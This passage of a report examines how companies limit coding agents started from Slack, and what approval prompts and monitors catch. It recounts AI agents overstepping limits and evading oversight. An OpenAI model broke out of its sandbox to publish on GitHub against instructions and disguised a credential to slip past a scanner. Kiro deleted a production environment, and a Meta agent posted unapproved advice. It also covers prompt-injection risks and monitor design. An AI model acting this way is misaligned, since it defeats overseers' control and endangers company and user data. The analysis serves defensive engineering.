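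In the refund example, the company could let one agent investigate alerts with access only to error logs. An engineer would then start a separate session to change the code. If the engineer pasted the first agent's summary into that session, the summary might include the customer's hidden instruction. Writing the request from scratch takes a few minutes and keeps the customer's words away from the agent that can change the payment code.

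## Stripe, Ramp and Anthropic: companies that start much of their coding from chat

Stripe, Ramp and Anthropic each run their own coding agent that employees can start from Slack, and each says its agent produces a large part of its finished code changes. Stripe processes online payments and Ramp issues corporate cards, so both handle other companies' money. All three have described their agents in public, usually with something to promote. Stripe's posts end with a job advertisement, Anthropic sells Claude Tag, and Ramp's engineers have given many of the details in interviews and customer stories for Ramp's suppliers.

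### Stripe: unattended agents on machines without customer data

Stripe calls its agents minions. *Minions*, by the Stripe engineer Alistair Gray, describes how a colleague tags the Slack app in a thread about a change, and the minion reads the whole thread and any links in it. Before the model starts work, an ordinary program opens the links that look relevant and gives the model their contents. If someone in the refund thread had linked to the customer's support ticket, the minion would have the customer's words from the start.

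Engineers can also start minions from a command line, a web page or several internal systems. When Stripe's test system finds a test that fails only some of the time, it opens a ticket with a button for starting a minion, so a person still decides whether to run it.

Each minion works on a devbox, an Amazon cloud server that holds Stripe's source code and runs services under development. Stripe's engineers also write code on devboxes, and many use a new one for each task. In the second part of Stripe's *Minions*, Gray writes that devboxes run in Stripe's test environment, so minions cannot reach real user data, production services or arbitrary network addresses. The first part describes devboxes as cut off from the internet altogether. That may be true of the machine itself, but a minion's tools have wider access.

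The tools come from Toolshed, an internal MCP server with nearly 500 tools, some for outside software services. A minion gets a small selection by default, and engineers can add groups of tools to their own minions. According to Gray, a security framework stops minions from using tools destructively, but he doesn't mention any similar protection against disclosing private information. If an engineer added a tool that comments on tickets in an outside service, a manipulated minion could copy private code into a comment without destroying anything. Gray also doesn't explain whether minions use the engineer's accounts or their own, although he says personal credentials are a particular danger with unattended agents.

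Stripe lets minions run any command on a devbox without confirmation. Gray justifies this by arguing that a mistake can't do damage beyond that machine. The argument is convincing for a deleted file, but less so for the code a minion writes, because the minion pushes that code to Stripe's test system, which runs it. Cline's triage job also had no release keys, but a shared cache connected it to a job that had them.

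A minion follows what Stripe calls a blueprint, which alternates between steps where the model decides what to do and steps that run fixed code. The model writes the change, but it cannot skip the style checks because fixed code runs them. Stripe's test system then selects the relevant tests from more than three million. It applies automatic fixes where they exist and sends the remaining failures back to the minion, which gets one more attempt. After a second round of tests, the branch goes back to the engineer.

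The engineer inspects the code, opens the pull request and asks another Stripe engineer to review it. If both engineers do these checks, two people have seen the change before Stripe merges it, including one who did not request it.

### Ramp: an engineer's tools, with read-only keys

Three Ramp employees built the first version of the company's agent, Inspect, in two weeks, according to Linear, whose issue tracker Ramp uses. Anyone at the company can start it from a web page, a browser extension or Slack, where "@Inspect, fix this" is often enough. InfoQ (2026) reported that several people can watch and guide a session at the same time. Austin Ray, a Ramp engineer, said in Anthropic's *Office Hours* that Inspect spread mainly through Slack, as people saw colleagues mention it in threads.

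In the same interview, Ramp's chief technology officer, Rahul Sengottuvelu, said that automations now start more Inspect sessions than people do. Ramp also has an On-call Assistant, built on Claude Code, which investigates every incident assigned to an engineer, including customer support tickets, and posts its analysis in the incident's Slack channel. A customer who reports a fault can therefore start an agent inside Ramp without knowing it, and the report is presumably among the first things the agent reads.

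Each Inspect session runs in a virtual machine (a simulated computer) that Ramp rents from the cloud company Modal. Ramp explains in *Why We Built Our Own Background Agent* that the machine has the databases and services an engineer would have locally, and connects to GitHub, Slack, the build system and several monitoring tools. Ramp refreshes the machine's saved image every 30 minutes, so a session starts with recent code.

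Ramp wants Inspect never to lack context or tools. Sengottuvelu also said that Ramp gives the model what it needs "but nothing more", which is harder to do if the agent should have everything an engineer has. He confirmed that agents get read-only keys for data and monitoring services. The security team helped set up the keys and the network policies, but he did not say which outside hosts those policies allow.

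*Inside Ramp's software factory*, a profile by Port, which sells software to engineering teams, adds that Inspect can query the data warehouse and a sanitised, read-only copy of the production database. Read-only access does not prevent a leak, so the risk depends largely on how thoroughly Ramp sanitises the data. Inspect also reads error reports and support tickets.

According to an April 2026 summary of Ramp's post, Inspect uses users' GitHub authorisation to create pull requests on their behalf. If the pull request carries the requester's name, someone else has to give any approval the repository requires.

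A second agent reviews every pull request before a human does. Port reports that this cut the wait for useful comments from hours to minutes. Some teams write files telling the reviewing agent what to look for in their code. Ramp's accounts describe engineers reviewing the results, but don't specify how many must approve or whether any changes can be merged without human review.

Sengottuvelu looks for tasks where a bug could do little harm. He had Claude Fable, an Anthropic model, write a large piece of code for Ramp's test system and deliberately did not read it. Ramp then ran it alongside the existing version for a few weeks to compare them. This is a good way to find ordinary errors, because nothing depends on the new code during the trial. It is less useful for finding security problems. A test system may hold keys that the product's own code lacks, as Cline's build pipeline did, and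 comparing results might not show that the new code had copied one.

Another Ramp agent writes code that connects to other companies' services. Along with the diff, each pull request shows the reviewer the requests the new code sent, the replies it received and screen recordings of the tests. The system keeps test passwords in encrypted storage and out of the text the model sees.

### Anthropic: more automated review and fewer details about the machine

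Anthropic (2026) wrote in July that it had run on Claude in Slack for the past year. Its employees use an internal version. *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026) is an interview with Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar, who work on Claude Code at Anthropic. Wu described asking Claude Tag for a first version of a feature, then bringing in a designer and finally an engineer, all in one session. Marketing staff have it copy the code and record a feature in use. Employees can also tell it to watch a channel and open a pull request for every bug report.

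The people who can start the agent therefore include many who do not program. Peng and Zhao's *Self-service data analytics in Slack* describes a related agent that answers data questions from anyone in the company. Wu advises companies to keep most channels public so that Claude can search them for context, but this also makes a misleading message in one channel more likely to influence work elsewhere. Shihipar warned that if users can post in a feedback channel, a bot that reads the channel also reads their posts. He gave this as a reason for companies not to build their own Slack bots, which is also a reason to buy Anthropic's.

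Anthropic's staff say much less about where the internal version runs, which hosts it can contact and whether it can read customer data. They say customers can give the agent its own accounts, and keys that it can use but not see. Neither Wu nor Shihipar said whether the internal version is set up the same way.

At least some of these agents can affect live products. In *Office Hours*, Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, described having Claude Tag run a product experiment. Claude Tag wrote the code and checked the next day that the groups were balanced. It then showed the new version to more users and, a couple of weeks later, opened another pull request to make the change permanent. Cherny said he had "stamped the pull request, but the rest was just Claude". He did not mention anyone approving the wider release. Stripe's minions could not do this from a devbox, which has no access to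 production services.

Almost everyone at Anthropic also uses auto mode, in which a second model checks each action the agent attempts. In Claude Code, this model can allow a network request out of the sandbox if it rates the request as sensible, whereas Stripe's network limit does not depend on a model's judgement. Wu told Willison that auto mode handles prompt injection better than the average human reviewer, although it does not catch everything.

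Anthropic has gone furthest in removing people from code review. Designated owners must approve any change to its most important code. An automated reviewer checks every pull request and can be the only reviewer for what Wu called the "outer layers" of the products. The team spent more than six months getting to this point, and stopped human review for particular files only once the automated reviewer appeared to catch every problem there. When a change causes an incident, the team adds it to the reviewer's test cases so that later versions should catch similar mistakes.

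This differs from Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, which introduced the reviewer as a product and told customers that the tool would not approve pull requests because "that's still a human call". Both statements can be true if a person approves a change that only the automated reviewer has read, but that approval means much less.

O'Reilly reports from another interview that Anthropic's human reviewers look for design faults and obvious problems in most pull requests and assume that the code works. The pull request's author is responsible for any bugs, including those found after release, and Anthropic still expects engineers to understand every line that an agent writes for them. That is difficult if, as Wu said, each engineer produces about 200% more code than a year ago.

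### What the volume figures count

The companies measure different things, and all the figures come from them or their suppliers.

| Company and date | Claim | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Stripe, February 2026 | Over 1,000 a week, then over 1,300 | Merged pull requests with no human-written code |
| Ramp, January 2026 | About 60% | Share of merged pull requests |
| Ramp, May 2026 | About 75% | Share of merged pull requests |
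| Anthropic, June 2026 | 65% | Share of the product team's code |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | 65% | Share of pull requests |

Port dates Stripe's two figures to February, ten days apart. InfoQ (2026) repeated the higher one in March and quoted a Stripe manager, Cameron Bernhardt, as saying that people review all the code. In its 2026 *Developer keynote*, Stripe again said over 1,000 a week and added that employees had created over 57,000 pull requests in March with other AI assistance. At the higher figure of 1,300 a week, minions would have produced about 5,800 that month, or roughly one for every ten from the other tools. Most AI-assisted coding at Stripe therefore seems to start without a minion.

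Ramp's share reached about 30% within a couple of months of the launch of Inspect's second version in November 2025, then rose quickly. *How Ramp built a full context background coding agent on Modal* (Workman, 2026) put it at over half in February, which fits Port's timeline. These percentages include work that automations started, so they do not show how much of Ramp's code began with a message from a person.

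Anthropic's 65% figure has been described in three different ways. In June, Anthropic said that its internal version of Claude Tag created 65% of the product team's code. In July, Wu told Willison that it "lands" 65% of that team's pull requests, meaning they are merged. A notice for an Anthropic event on 9 July said that it "opens" roughly 65% of "our" pull requests, without limiting the claim to one team. An agent that opens 65% of pull requests might account for a smaller share of the merged ones if people reject its work more often, and for a different share of the code if its changes are shorter or longer than average. When Willison asked whether the figure covered all of Anthropic, Wu said that it covered only product engineering, which is the safest reading.

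These numbers don't measure safety. A company could merge thousands of pull requests a week from an agent that has too many credentials, and the count would not reveal the risk before somebody misused them. Counts of merged pull requests also leave out failed attempts. Stripe has not said how many minion runs end in a merge, and Ramp encourages people to run several versions of a request and keep the best.

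### Reusing controls that companies built for human developers

Stripe built devboxes long before coding agents existed, because its engineers needed to work on several tasks at once and experiment without damaging anything important. Agents need the same things, so Stripe did not have to design a new environment for them.

The other controls also work for coding agents, for a similar reason. A network rule blocks a connection whether a person or a program attempts it. An automated test runs the code whoever wrote it, and a rule that requires a colleague's approval applies to every change to the protected branch. Human developers make mistakes too, so companies that handle payments had reasons to build these controls even if they didn't expect to use AI.

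They were less prepared for a coding agent that might follow a stranger's instructions. A human engineer will probably ignore or report a line in a customer's ticket that asks for a signature check to be removed. Tests catch the missing check only if one of them sends an unsigned request to the refund page, and an agent that can edit the tests might remove that test too. A devbox without customer data still contains the company's source code. Companies therefore need some added controls for agents, such as tighter limits on tools and separate approval for changes to tests.

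A company whose programmers work on laptops with a copy of the customer database has more to do before it starts an agent from Slack. A sensible order would be:

1. Set up a test environment with invented or sanitised data, and create keys that work only there. Otherwise, every later limit has to protect real customer records from the agent.
2. Give each task a fresh machine and delete it afterwards. A company can rent these, as Ramp does.
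3. Block outside hosts except those the work requires, and check what the agent's tools can send out by other routes.
4. Run tests automatically on every proposed change, beginning with the code that the agent will edit.
5. Require approval from someone other than the requester before anyone can merge the change.

Building the agent may take less work than building the tests it relies on. Three people built Ramp's first version in two weeks, and Port says only about five people are now directly responsible for Inspect, although more than 150 engineers have contributed to it. Stripe accumulated its three million tests over years of ordinary development. A small company needs far fewer, but it does need tests for any code it lets an agent work on. If it has good tests for its website and none for its payment code, it should start with the website.

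A company that buys an agent still has to do this work. Anthropic can supply the sandbox and defences against prompt injection, but it cannot know whether a customer's tests cover refunds or whether a key labelled "test" also gives access to the live database.

### Missing defect and incident rates

Neither Stripe's two posts nor the accounts from Ramp and Anthropic give a defect, rollback or incident rate for code that agents wrote. Port lists Stripe's published metrics as the number of pull requests, tools and tests, and the limit on test rounds. For Ramp, Port lists the share of pull requests, the number of sessions, and the number and cost of integrations, and notes that the share of pull requests does not measure code quality.

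Anthropic comes closest. The share of its pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after it introduced automated review. This suggests that human reviewers had been missing things, but some of the comments may be wrong, and the figures do not show how many faults still reached users. Peng and Zhao report that Claude answers data questions with about 95% accuracy, but Anthropic has given no comparable figure for its code. Wu's description of incident reviews confirms that some changes have caused incidents, but Wu does not say how many, or whether people or agents wrote them.

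A useful measure would be the share of agents' merged changes that a company reverses or urgently repairs within, say, 30 days. The company would need to compare this rate with the rate for human changes of similar size and difficulty. Minions fix many small problems, so they might have a lower rate than engineers because their tasks are easier.

Security failures are harder to count because a successful theft may leave no broken code behind. Even rare failures could matter. Port reports that Inspect had passed one million sessions by July 2026. If one session in 100,000 had leaked something, that would be ten leaks, and Ramp's share of merged pull requests would not reveal any of them. A company can test for such failures by planting harmless instructions in tickets and threads, as Pluto did with Claude Tag, then counting how often the agent tries to follow them and how often the network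 or a missing permission stops it.

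## Amazon, Meta and OpenAI: limits imposed after agents caused harm or broke instructions

AI agents at Amazon, Meta and OpenAI have contributed to an outage, exposed data and violated instructions after employees gave them ordinary tasks, without any outsider tricking them. As far as the published accounts show, nobody started these agents by mentioning them in Slack, but agents started from chat can have the same kinds of access and often work with less supervision.

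The companies explained the failures differently. Amazon blamed access settings and human error, Meta pointed to the employee who acted on an agent's advice, and OpenAI found fault with both its model and its safeguards.

### Amazon Web Services: a deleted environment

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, let the company's coding agent Kiro change a system that customers use. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted the service for 13 hours, according to a Financial Times report relayed by The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. The Financial Times relied on four unnamed people, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. One of them said the engineers had let the agent resolve a problem without intervention.

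Amazon replied that the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a tool customers use to track their AWS spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that it had received no customer enquiries about the fault. Amazon called the event brief but gave no duration. Even if the outage lasted 13 hours, the damage was small.

Amazon attributed the interruption to "user error", specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions that a person or program uses). The engineer involved had more permissions than expected, and Kiro apparently used them. According to The Decoder, Amazon also called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence and said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with them.

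AWS then added several safeguards, but Amazon named only one: mandatory peer review for production access (access to the systems that customers use). This could mean that a colleague reviews each grant of access, which might have revealed the misconfigured role, or each change made with that access, which would have given the reviewer a chance to stop the deletion.

According to a blog post in the AI Incident Database, engineers already needed a colleague's approval for production changes, but Kiro's actions did not trigger this requirement. If so, the agent bypassed a check that an engineer working by hand would have faced. The blog post is weak evidence, and Amazon's post does not confirm its account.

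Amazon also disputes how many outages there were. The Financial Times reported at least two involving AI tools. Amazon first said the second had not affected a "customer facing AWS service", then called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Neither statement rules out a fault in another part of Amazon, but the company has described only the December outage.

### What Amazon's sign-off rule covered

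The rule that attracted the most attention came from a different part of the company. In early March 2026, Amazon's shopping website and app failed for nearly six hours, and customers could not check out or see prices. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the outage was one of four high-severity incidents in one week.

Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president responsible for the retail site's technology, devoted a weekly meeting to the outages. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quotes a briefing note that described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. According to the note, junior and mid-level engineers needed a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change. Fortune (2026) described this rule as one of the guardrails that Amazon would use the meeting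 to implement, which suggests it was not yet in force.

Someone removed the reference to generative AI from the document before the meeting. Roytburg reports that the Financial Times saw both versions. The deletion alone does not show whether the author found that the claim was wrong or did not want it to circulate.

Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. It said only one of the recent incidents involved an AI tool and none involved code written by AI. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon still described the cause as unrelated to AI, because its systems had let a user error spread further than it should have. That explains the size of the outage but not the tool's bad advice.

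A third report, from NDTV, is also relevant to Amazon's denial. Citing Business Insider and internal documents, it describes a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 critical systems that directly affect shoppers. Engineers had to get two reviews and document their changes before deploying them. Roytburg reports that Treadwell wrote of bringing "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of the retail site.

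| Reported measure | Where it applied | Which changes it covered | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review for production access | AWS | Not limited to AI tools in Amazon's description | Confirmed by Amazon |
| Sign-off by a senior engineer | Retail technology | AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers | In the briefing note, but Amazon denies introducing it |
| Two reviews and documentation | 335 critical retail systems | Changes to those systems | Press report of internal documents |

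All three accounts could be true: Treadwell may have proposed a rule for AI-assisted changes, while Amazon adopted one based on which system an engineer was changing. Amazon's denial would then be literally true, although engineers who used AI on the systems covered by the rule would still have faced more review. No public document confirms this sequence, so it would be wrong to cite the sign-off rule as established Amazon policy. It would also be wrong to describe the rule as the response to Kiro's outage, which happened at AWS three months earlier.

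A rule for particular systems is easier to enforce than a rule for AI-assisted changes. A company can configure its deployment software to require two reviews for every change to the checkout page, but the software may be unable to detect whether AI assisted an engineer. In the wiki incident, a rule for AI-written code would not have covered the change if the engineer read the tool's advice and then made the change by hand. A rule for AI-assisted changes might have, but only if the engineer considered the advice to be assistance and declared it.

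In *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, Quinn (2026) dates Amazon's two replies to around 20 February and 11 March, and reads them as attempts to cope with bad news more than to inform customers. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has an interest in protecting it. The Financial Times relied on unnamed sources for its account of the December outage, and Amazon says the newspaper corrected some of its first claims about the March incidents.

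### Meta: advice posted without approval

In March 2026 a software engineer at Meta used an internal agent to analyse a technical question a colleague had posted on a company forum. The Information reported that the agent posted its answer there without the engineer's approval. The Verge, quoted in Slashdot's *Rogue AI Triggers Serious Security Incident At Meta* (2026), added that only the engineer was supposed to see the answer.

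The advice was wrong. An employee acted on it, and for nearly two hours unauthorized employees could access systems containing sensitive company and user data. Meta classified the incident as Sev 1, its second-highest severity level. The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* reports that Meta found no evidence that anyone exploited the access or made data public. According to Privacy Guides' *Severe Meta Cybersecurity Incident Caused by AI Agent* (2026), the employee who followed the advice was the one who had asked the question.

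Meta's spokesperson, whom The Verge names as Clayton, said the agent had only answered a question. Clayton said the engineer who acted on the answer could have prevented the incident by knowing better or making other checks. Clayton also said that a footer identified the post as automated and that the employee's own reply showed they knew this.

Forum readers could see from the footer that a machine had written the answer, but not whether anyone had checked it. They could reasonably have assumed that the engineer who ran the agent had read it before it appeared. Meta has not published the advice, so outsiders cannot tell how obvious the mistake was.

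The agent needed only enough access to read a question and post a reply to contribute to this incident, because the person who followed the reply had permission to change who could see the data. Nik Kairinos, who runs an AI safety company, argues in ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* that most organisations do not plan for this kind of threat. He sells a product for managing AI risks, but his description fits the facts.

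The same thing could happen in a Slack thread. Suppose the engineer in the refund example asks an agent why a report won't load, and the agent wrongly replies that the reporting account needs wider access to the payments database. If a colleague changes the setting by hand, there is no pull request, so GitHub's required approvals don't apply. Giving the agent a read-only key or a sealed sandbox wouldn't prevent the mistake either.

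Meta confirmed the incident without announcing a new rule. Two limits would address what happened. The agent could show its answer privately and post it only after the engineer clicked a button, and Meta could require a second person to approve any change that widens access to user data, whoever suggested it. The first limit would have kept the answer off the forum until the engineer approved it, but the engineer might have done so without noticing the error.

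The software would have to enforce that button, because an agent may not wait when told to. In February, Summer Yue, head of safety at Meta's AI division, described how an OpenClaw agent deleted her emails despite clear instructions not to and ignored her commands to stop.

### OpenAI: a result that was meant to stay in Slack

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes the clearest case of an agent breaking an instruction. OpenAI had built a model to work alone for very long periods and had used it to disprove a mathematical conjecture. A limited group of employees was using it under monitoring.

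In one internal test, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It found an improvement in how the training slows down towards the end. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, but the model followed the contest's instructions to submit results as a pull request on GitHub.

The model's sandbox was supposed to block outside sites. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness, found one and opened a pull request in the contest's public repository. Earlier models had given up on this part of the task when they could not reach GitHub.

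The model followed the contest's instructions over those of the people who had assigned the work. This resembles a prompt injection, although no attacker had written the contest's instructions to deceive an AI. A chat-triggered agent could face the same conflict in any repository with a contributor guide. If the requester asks for a private draft but the guide calls for public submissions, the agent must follow the requester's instructions.

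OpenAI closed the pull request quickly, but other contestants had already seen it. Six successive record-setting entries cited it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The disclosure did little apparent harm, since it concerned a method for a public contest. If the model had posted customer data or an unreleased product's code, closing the pull request would not have contained the leak either.

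In a second incident, the model was working on a problem and found that other systems had submitted successful solutions, which were private. It tried to retrieve them from the system that evaluated the answers. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected a credential, so the model disguised the credential. It wrote, both in its reasoning and in comments to the user, that it was doing this to avoid the scanner.

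OpenAI paused internal access to the model because of incidents like these. It then wrote new tests based on the failures and trained the model to remember instructions better, because its models had become worse at this during long tasks. It also let users see more clearly what the model had done in a session and added a monitor that could interrupt the work.

### Monitoring a whole sequence of actions

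Many approval systems check one action at a time: they allow ordinary commands, block forbidden ones and refer sensitive ones to a person. OpenAI found this inadequate for the new model because a series of permitted steps could lead to an outcome that nobody would have approved.

In the refund example, an engineer might tell the agent to keep the customer's records out of the pull request. The agent reads a failing record, which it is allowed to do. It then writes a test, which is part of the task, copies the record into it as sample data, and adds the test to the pull request. Checking only the last step might reveal nothing but an ordinary test file. Recognising the problem requires keeping track of the engineer's instruction and where the sample data came from.

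OpenAI's new monitor checks a session as it runs for signs that the model is getting around a user's instruction or a safety limit. If it finds any, it can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews what happened and can let the work continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI deliberately made the first version cautious and has since tuned it to interrupt less often.

This kind of monitoring suits the GitHub incident particularly well because the model searched for a way out for an hour, which would have given a monitor time to intervene well before the pull request appeared. At Meta, a monitor would have had fewer actions to examine, because the agent only had to analyse a question and post one answer. An agent that deletes an environment with a single permitted command may also finish before a monitor reacts, unless the monitor can hold the command back. Actions that people cannot undo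 therefore still need individual approval, even with sequence monitoring.

OpenAI's monitor alerts "the user", but an agent in a shared channel may have several users. The person who requested the work may have logged off, or may be impatient for the result and dismiss the alert. Someone else may have set the limit that the agent is breaking, in an earlier message in the thread. A company that wants similar monitoring for an agent in Slack has to decide who receives the alert and who may restart the work.

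Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the bad actions, and OpenAI rated the actions they missed as low in severity, but it gave no numbers. The replays could not reproduce events exactly, and the model did not always attempt the same thing again.

Some of the missed actions seem more serious than their rating. In one, the model connected to its user's other machines without a good reason, and tried but failed to enter other employees' machines. In another, it issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on its machine, but the command timed out. The consequences were minor, but a different permission setting or a faster machine could have made them worse.

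OpenAI concluded that it could restore limited access. It uses its monitor in addition to the sandbox, which is the right arrangement given what the monitor missed in the replays.

### Whether a person could have done the same

Amazon says the December outage could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. Gizmodo accepts that a person could have made the same error, but objects that an AI agent made this one. Both points are true, but judging how much the agent contributed would require knowing how often engineers with the same permissions delete a working environment while repairing a fault.

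Amazon's statement that it has seen no evidence of more mistakes with AI tools addresses only part of the risk, because the expected number of incidents depends on how many changes a company makes as well as the chance that each goes wrong. Suppose an engineer makes ten production changes a week, and one change in 1,000 causes an outage. That is one outage every 100 weeks on average. If an agent lets the engineer make 100 changes a week with the same error rate, the average becomes one every ten weeks. The company could therefore need tighter limits even if the agent's error rate is no higher than its staff's.

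Amazon is right that permissions determine how much damage a mistake can do. A role without permission to delete the environment would have prevented the deletion, whether Kiro or a tired engineer attempted it. This supports general rules, such as narrower roles and peer review for everyone, but it doesn't mean an agent should have every permission its user has. An engineer may need to delete an environment once a year, while an agent repairing a small fault can work without that permission and ask for it if needed.

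The comparison is more complicated at Meta because the incident involved both wrong advice and an unapproved post. A person could have given the same wrong advice, as The Verge acknowledged, though a person might also have tested it first. The unapproved post was a failure of the agent and of the software that let it publish. An engineer does not normally publish an answer from private notes without deciding to. Meta therefore had reason to set one rule specific to agents, on posting, and one general rule, on changes to data access.

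OpenAI's case supports agent-specific rules most strongly. Few employees told to use only Slack would spend an hour breaking through a network restriction to publish a result on GitHub, as the model did, though a researcher might have submitted it there out of habit after reading the contest's instructions. An employer would probably treat breaking through the restriction as deliberate misconduct. OpenAI had trained the model to be persistent, which was useful for solving hard problems but harmful when it met a limit.

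The earlier models had stopped at the sandbox's limits, so the sandbox looked stronger than it was. A company that has tested an agent's limits with one model should test them again before switching to a more capable one. Products such as Claude Tag let administrators choose the model for each scope, and changing the model could weaken a limit even if the limit's own settings stay the same.

The following comparison applies five possible limits to the incidents, including the retail fault that began with the outdated wiki.

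| Limit | AWS environment | Amazon wiki advice | Meta forum post | OpenAI pull request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer permissions for the agent | Would have prevented the deletion | Little effect, since an engineer acted | Would have helped only if it covered posting | The agent had no permission and got round the block |
| A second person approves risky changes | Could have caught the deletion | Could have caught the mistake | Could have caught the change to data access | Would not have applied to a post made outside the permitted route |
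| A person approves each post | No effect | No effect, if the tool answered the engineer privately | Would have stopped the unapproved post | Would have worked only if the sandbox enforced it |
| Sequence monitoring | Uncertain | Little effect | Little effect | Had an hour in which to intervene |
| Fresh tests for each new model | Uncertain | Uncertain | Uncertain | Could have revealed the weak sandbox |

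The rule in the second row offers the widest protection, but it depends on the second person noticing the problem. A company could also apply it to its staff without mentioning AI. The measures in the last two rows are worth the effort mainly for agents, because a company can replace all its agents overnight with ones that are better at finding holes in its network, which doesn't usually happen with human staff.

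### Whether the new limits reduced incidents

Amazon has published no before-and-after figures for AWS or the retail site. Even a fall in outages after March would be hard to interpret. Four severe incidents in one week is presumably unusual for Amazon, so the following weeks would probably have been quieter without any new measure. Some engineers also told the Financial Times that job cuts had increased the number of urgent incidents, which Amazon disputed. If staffing played a part, a change in staffing could affect the number of outages even under the same review rules.

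To learn whether the two-review rule reduces severe incidents, Amazon would have to compare the number per 1,000 deployments in critical systems under the rule with the number in similar systems outside it. It would also need to record when an AI tool supplied code or advice. Without the advice category, the wiki incident would be counted as an ordinary human mistake.

Meta has not published any such evidence either. Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (November 2026) described employees receiving unrequested messages from Muse, but Muse is a separate consumer agent, so the report doesn't show whether Meta fixed the internal one.

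OpenAI offers more evidence, though it did not report a measured reduction. Besides the replay test, it reported that it had "not observed any serious circumvention of safeguards" in the several weeks since it began restoring access. The statement covers one model in limited use up to 20 July. OpenAI did not publish the number of sessions, so the absence of serious cases is as hard to weigh as the refusals in Pluto's small test of Claude Tag.

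OpenAI's count of circumventions also depends partly on the monitor itself, so any that it misses may never be counted unless someone finds them or they appear in another log. An independent team could look for missed cases with planted tests like Pluto's, using temptations such as a forbidden but reachable website instead of hidden instructions. The tests would need to include new situations, because OpenAI built its safeguards around the failures that it later replayed.

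## Do approval steps catch bad actions?

GitHub's extra approval for Copilot, Slack Code's sign-off and Amazon's reported rule for AI-assisted changes all depend on the approver recognising a bad change. Vendors and researchers have begun to measure how often approvers do. Much of the evidence on approving single actions comes from Claude Code, a coding agent that developers usually run on their own machines.

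An approval step can take three forms. With a prompt, a person allows or blocks one action, such as running a command, before the agent takes it. A classifier, here a model that judges whether an action is safe, can make that decision instead. A colleague can also review the finished pull request.

Coding agents started from chat normally show few or no approval prompts, because the requester has usually gone back to other work. Their changes are normally reviewed in a pull request instead. Stripe's minions run every command without confirmation, but GitHub's Copilot waits for a click before the automated tests run. Claude Tag also has an automatic permission checker, and any channel member except a guest can approve its permission requests.

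*Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), checked against the version of 12 November, lists auto mode, Claude Code's classifier, as the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan. Sessions built on Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for making agents, start with manual approval instead, so a company that uses it to build its own Slack agent must decide who will answer the approval prompts.

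### Permission prompts

Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives a figure of 97%.

Neither number measures how many harmful actions people approve. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 requests are harmful. A reviewer who approves 93% of requests at random would approve about nine of the harmful ones and reject about 69 harmless ones. A careful reviewer would also have a 93% approval rate if 70 of the 1,000 requests were harmful and the reviewer rejected exactly those.

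Anthropic has since tested approval prompts directly. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the command had no effect. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

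The testers caught six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed. If a tester and the classifier had both checked every command, they would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), only six more than the classifier alone.

Anthropic published this result to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also had little to lose, because they were working in a test environment. A developer might check a command more carefully if it could delete her own company's database. But low stakes do not easily explain why the testers did worse as a session went on, since the stakes stayed the same.

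People without a software background did much better in another experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 of them supervise an agent through a simulated day of tasks such as email and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who decided on each action separately stopped 59.7% of those seven.

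Differences between the tasks may explain the gap. Yan's participants only had to supervise, and they saw only 18 prompts, more than a third of which they should have refused. Anthropic's testers were trying to write code and met one dangerous command among many ordinary ones. Work with a real agent is closer to Anthropic's test in this respect.

Yan also tried standing rules. A second group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but participants let through about 60% of the overreaching actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved most of the agent's requests. Participants had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead. A company that sets its agent to "ask"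 before sending data therefore leaves the decision to whoever answers the prompt.

A third group relied on review by a model, which let through about 46%. Yan's study therefore did not show the large advantage Anthropic found for its classifier, although it used a different model, tasks and actions.

An approval prompt may also leave out what the person needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports fall into both groups). For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the command runs whatever code the file contains. The reports cover only failures, so they cannot show how often prompts prevented one.

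### Asking less often

If people stop reading after dozens of prompts, showing them fewer may help. In October 2025 Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* introduced sandboxing for Claude Code, which reduced prompts by 84% in internal use. The operating system limits which files the agent can change and which hosts it can contact, and the agent asks for permission only when it needs to go outside those limits.

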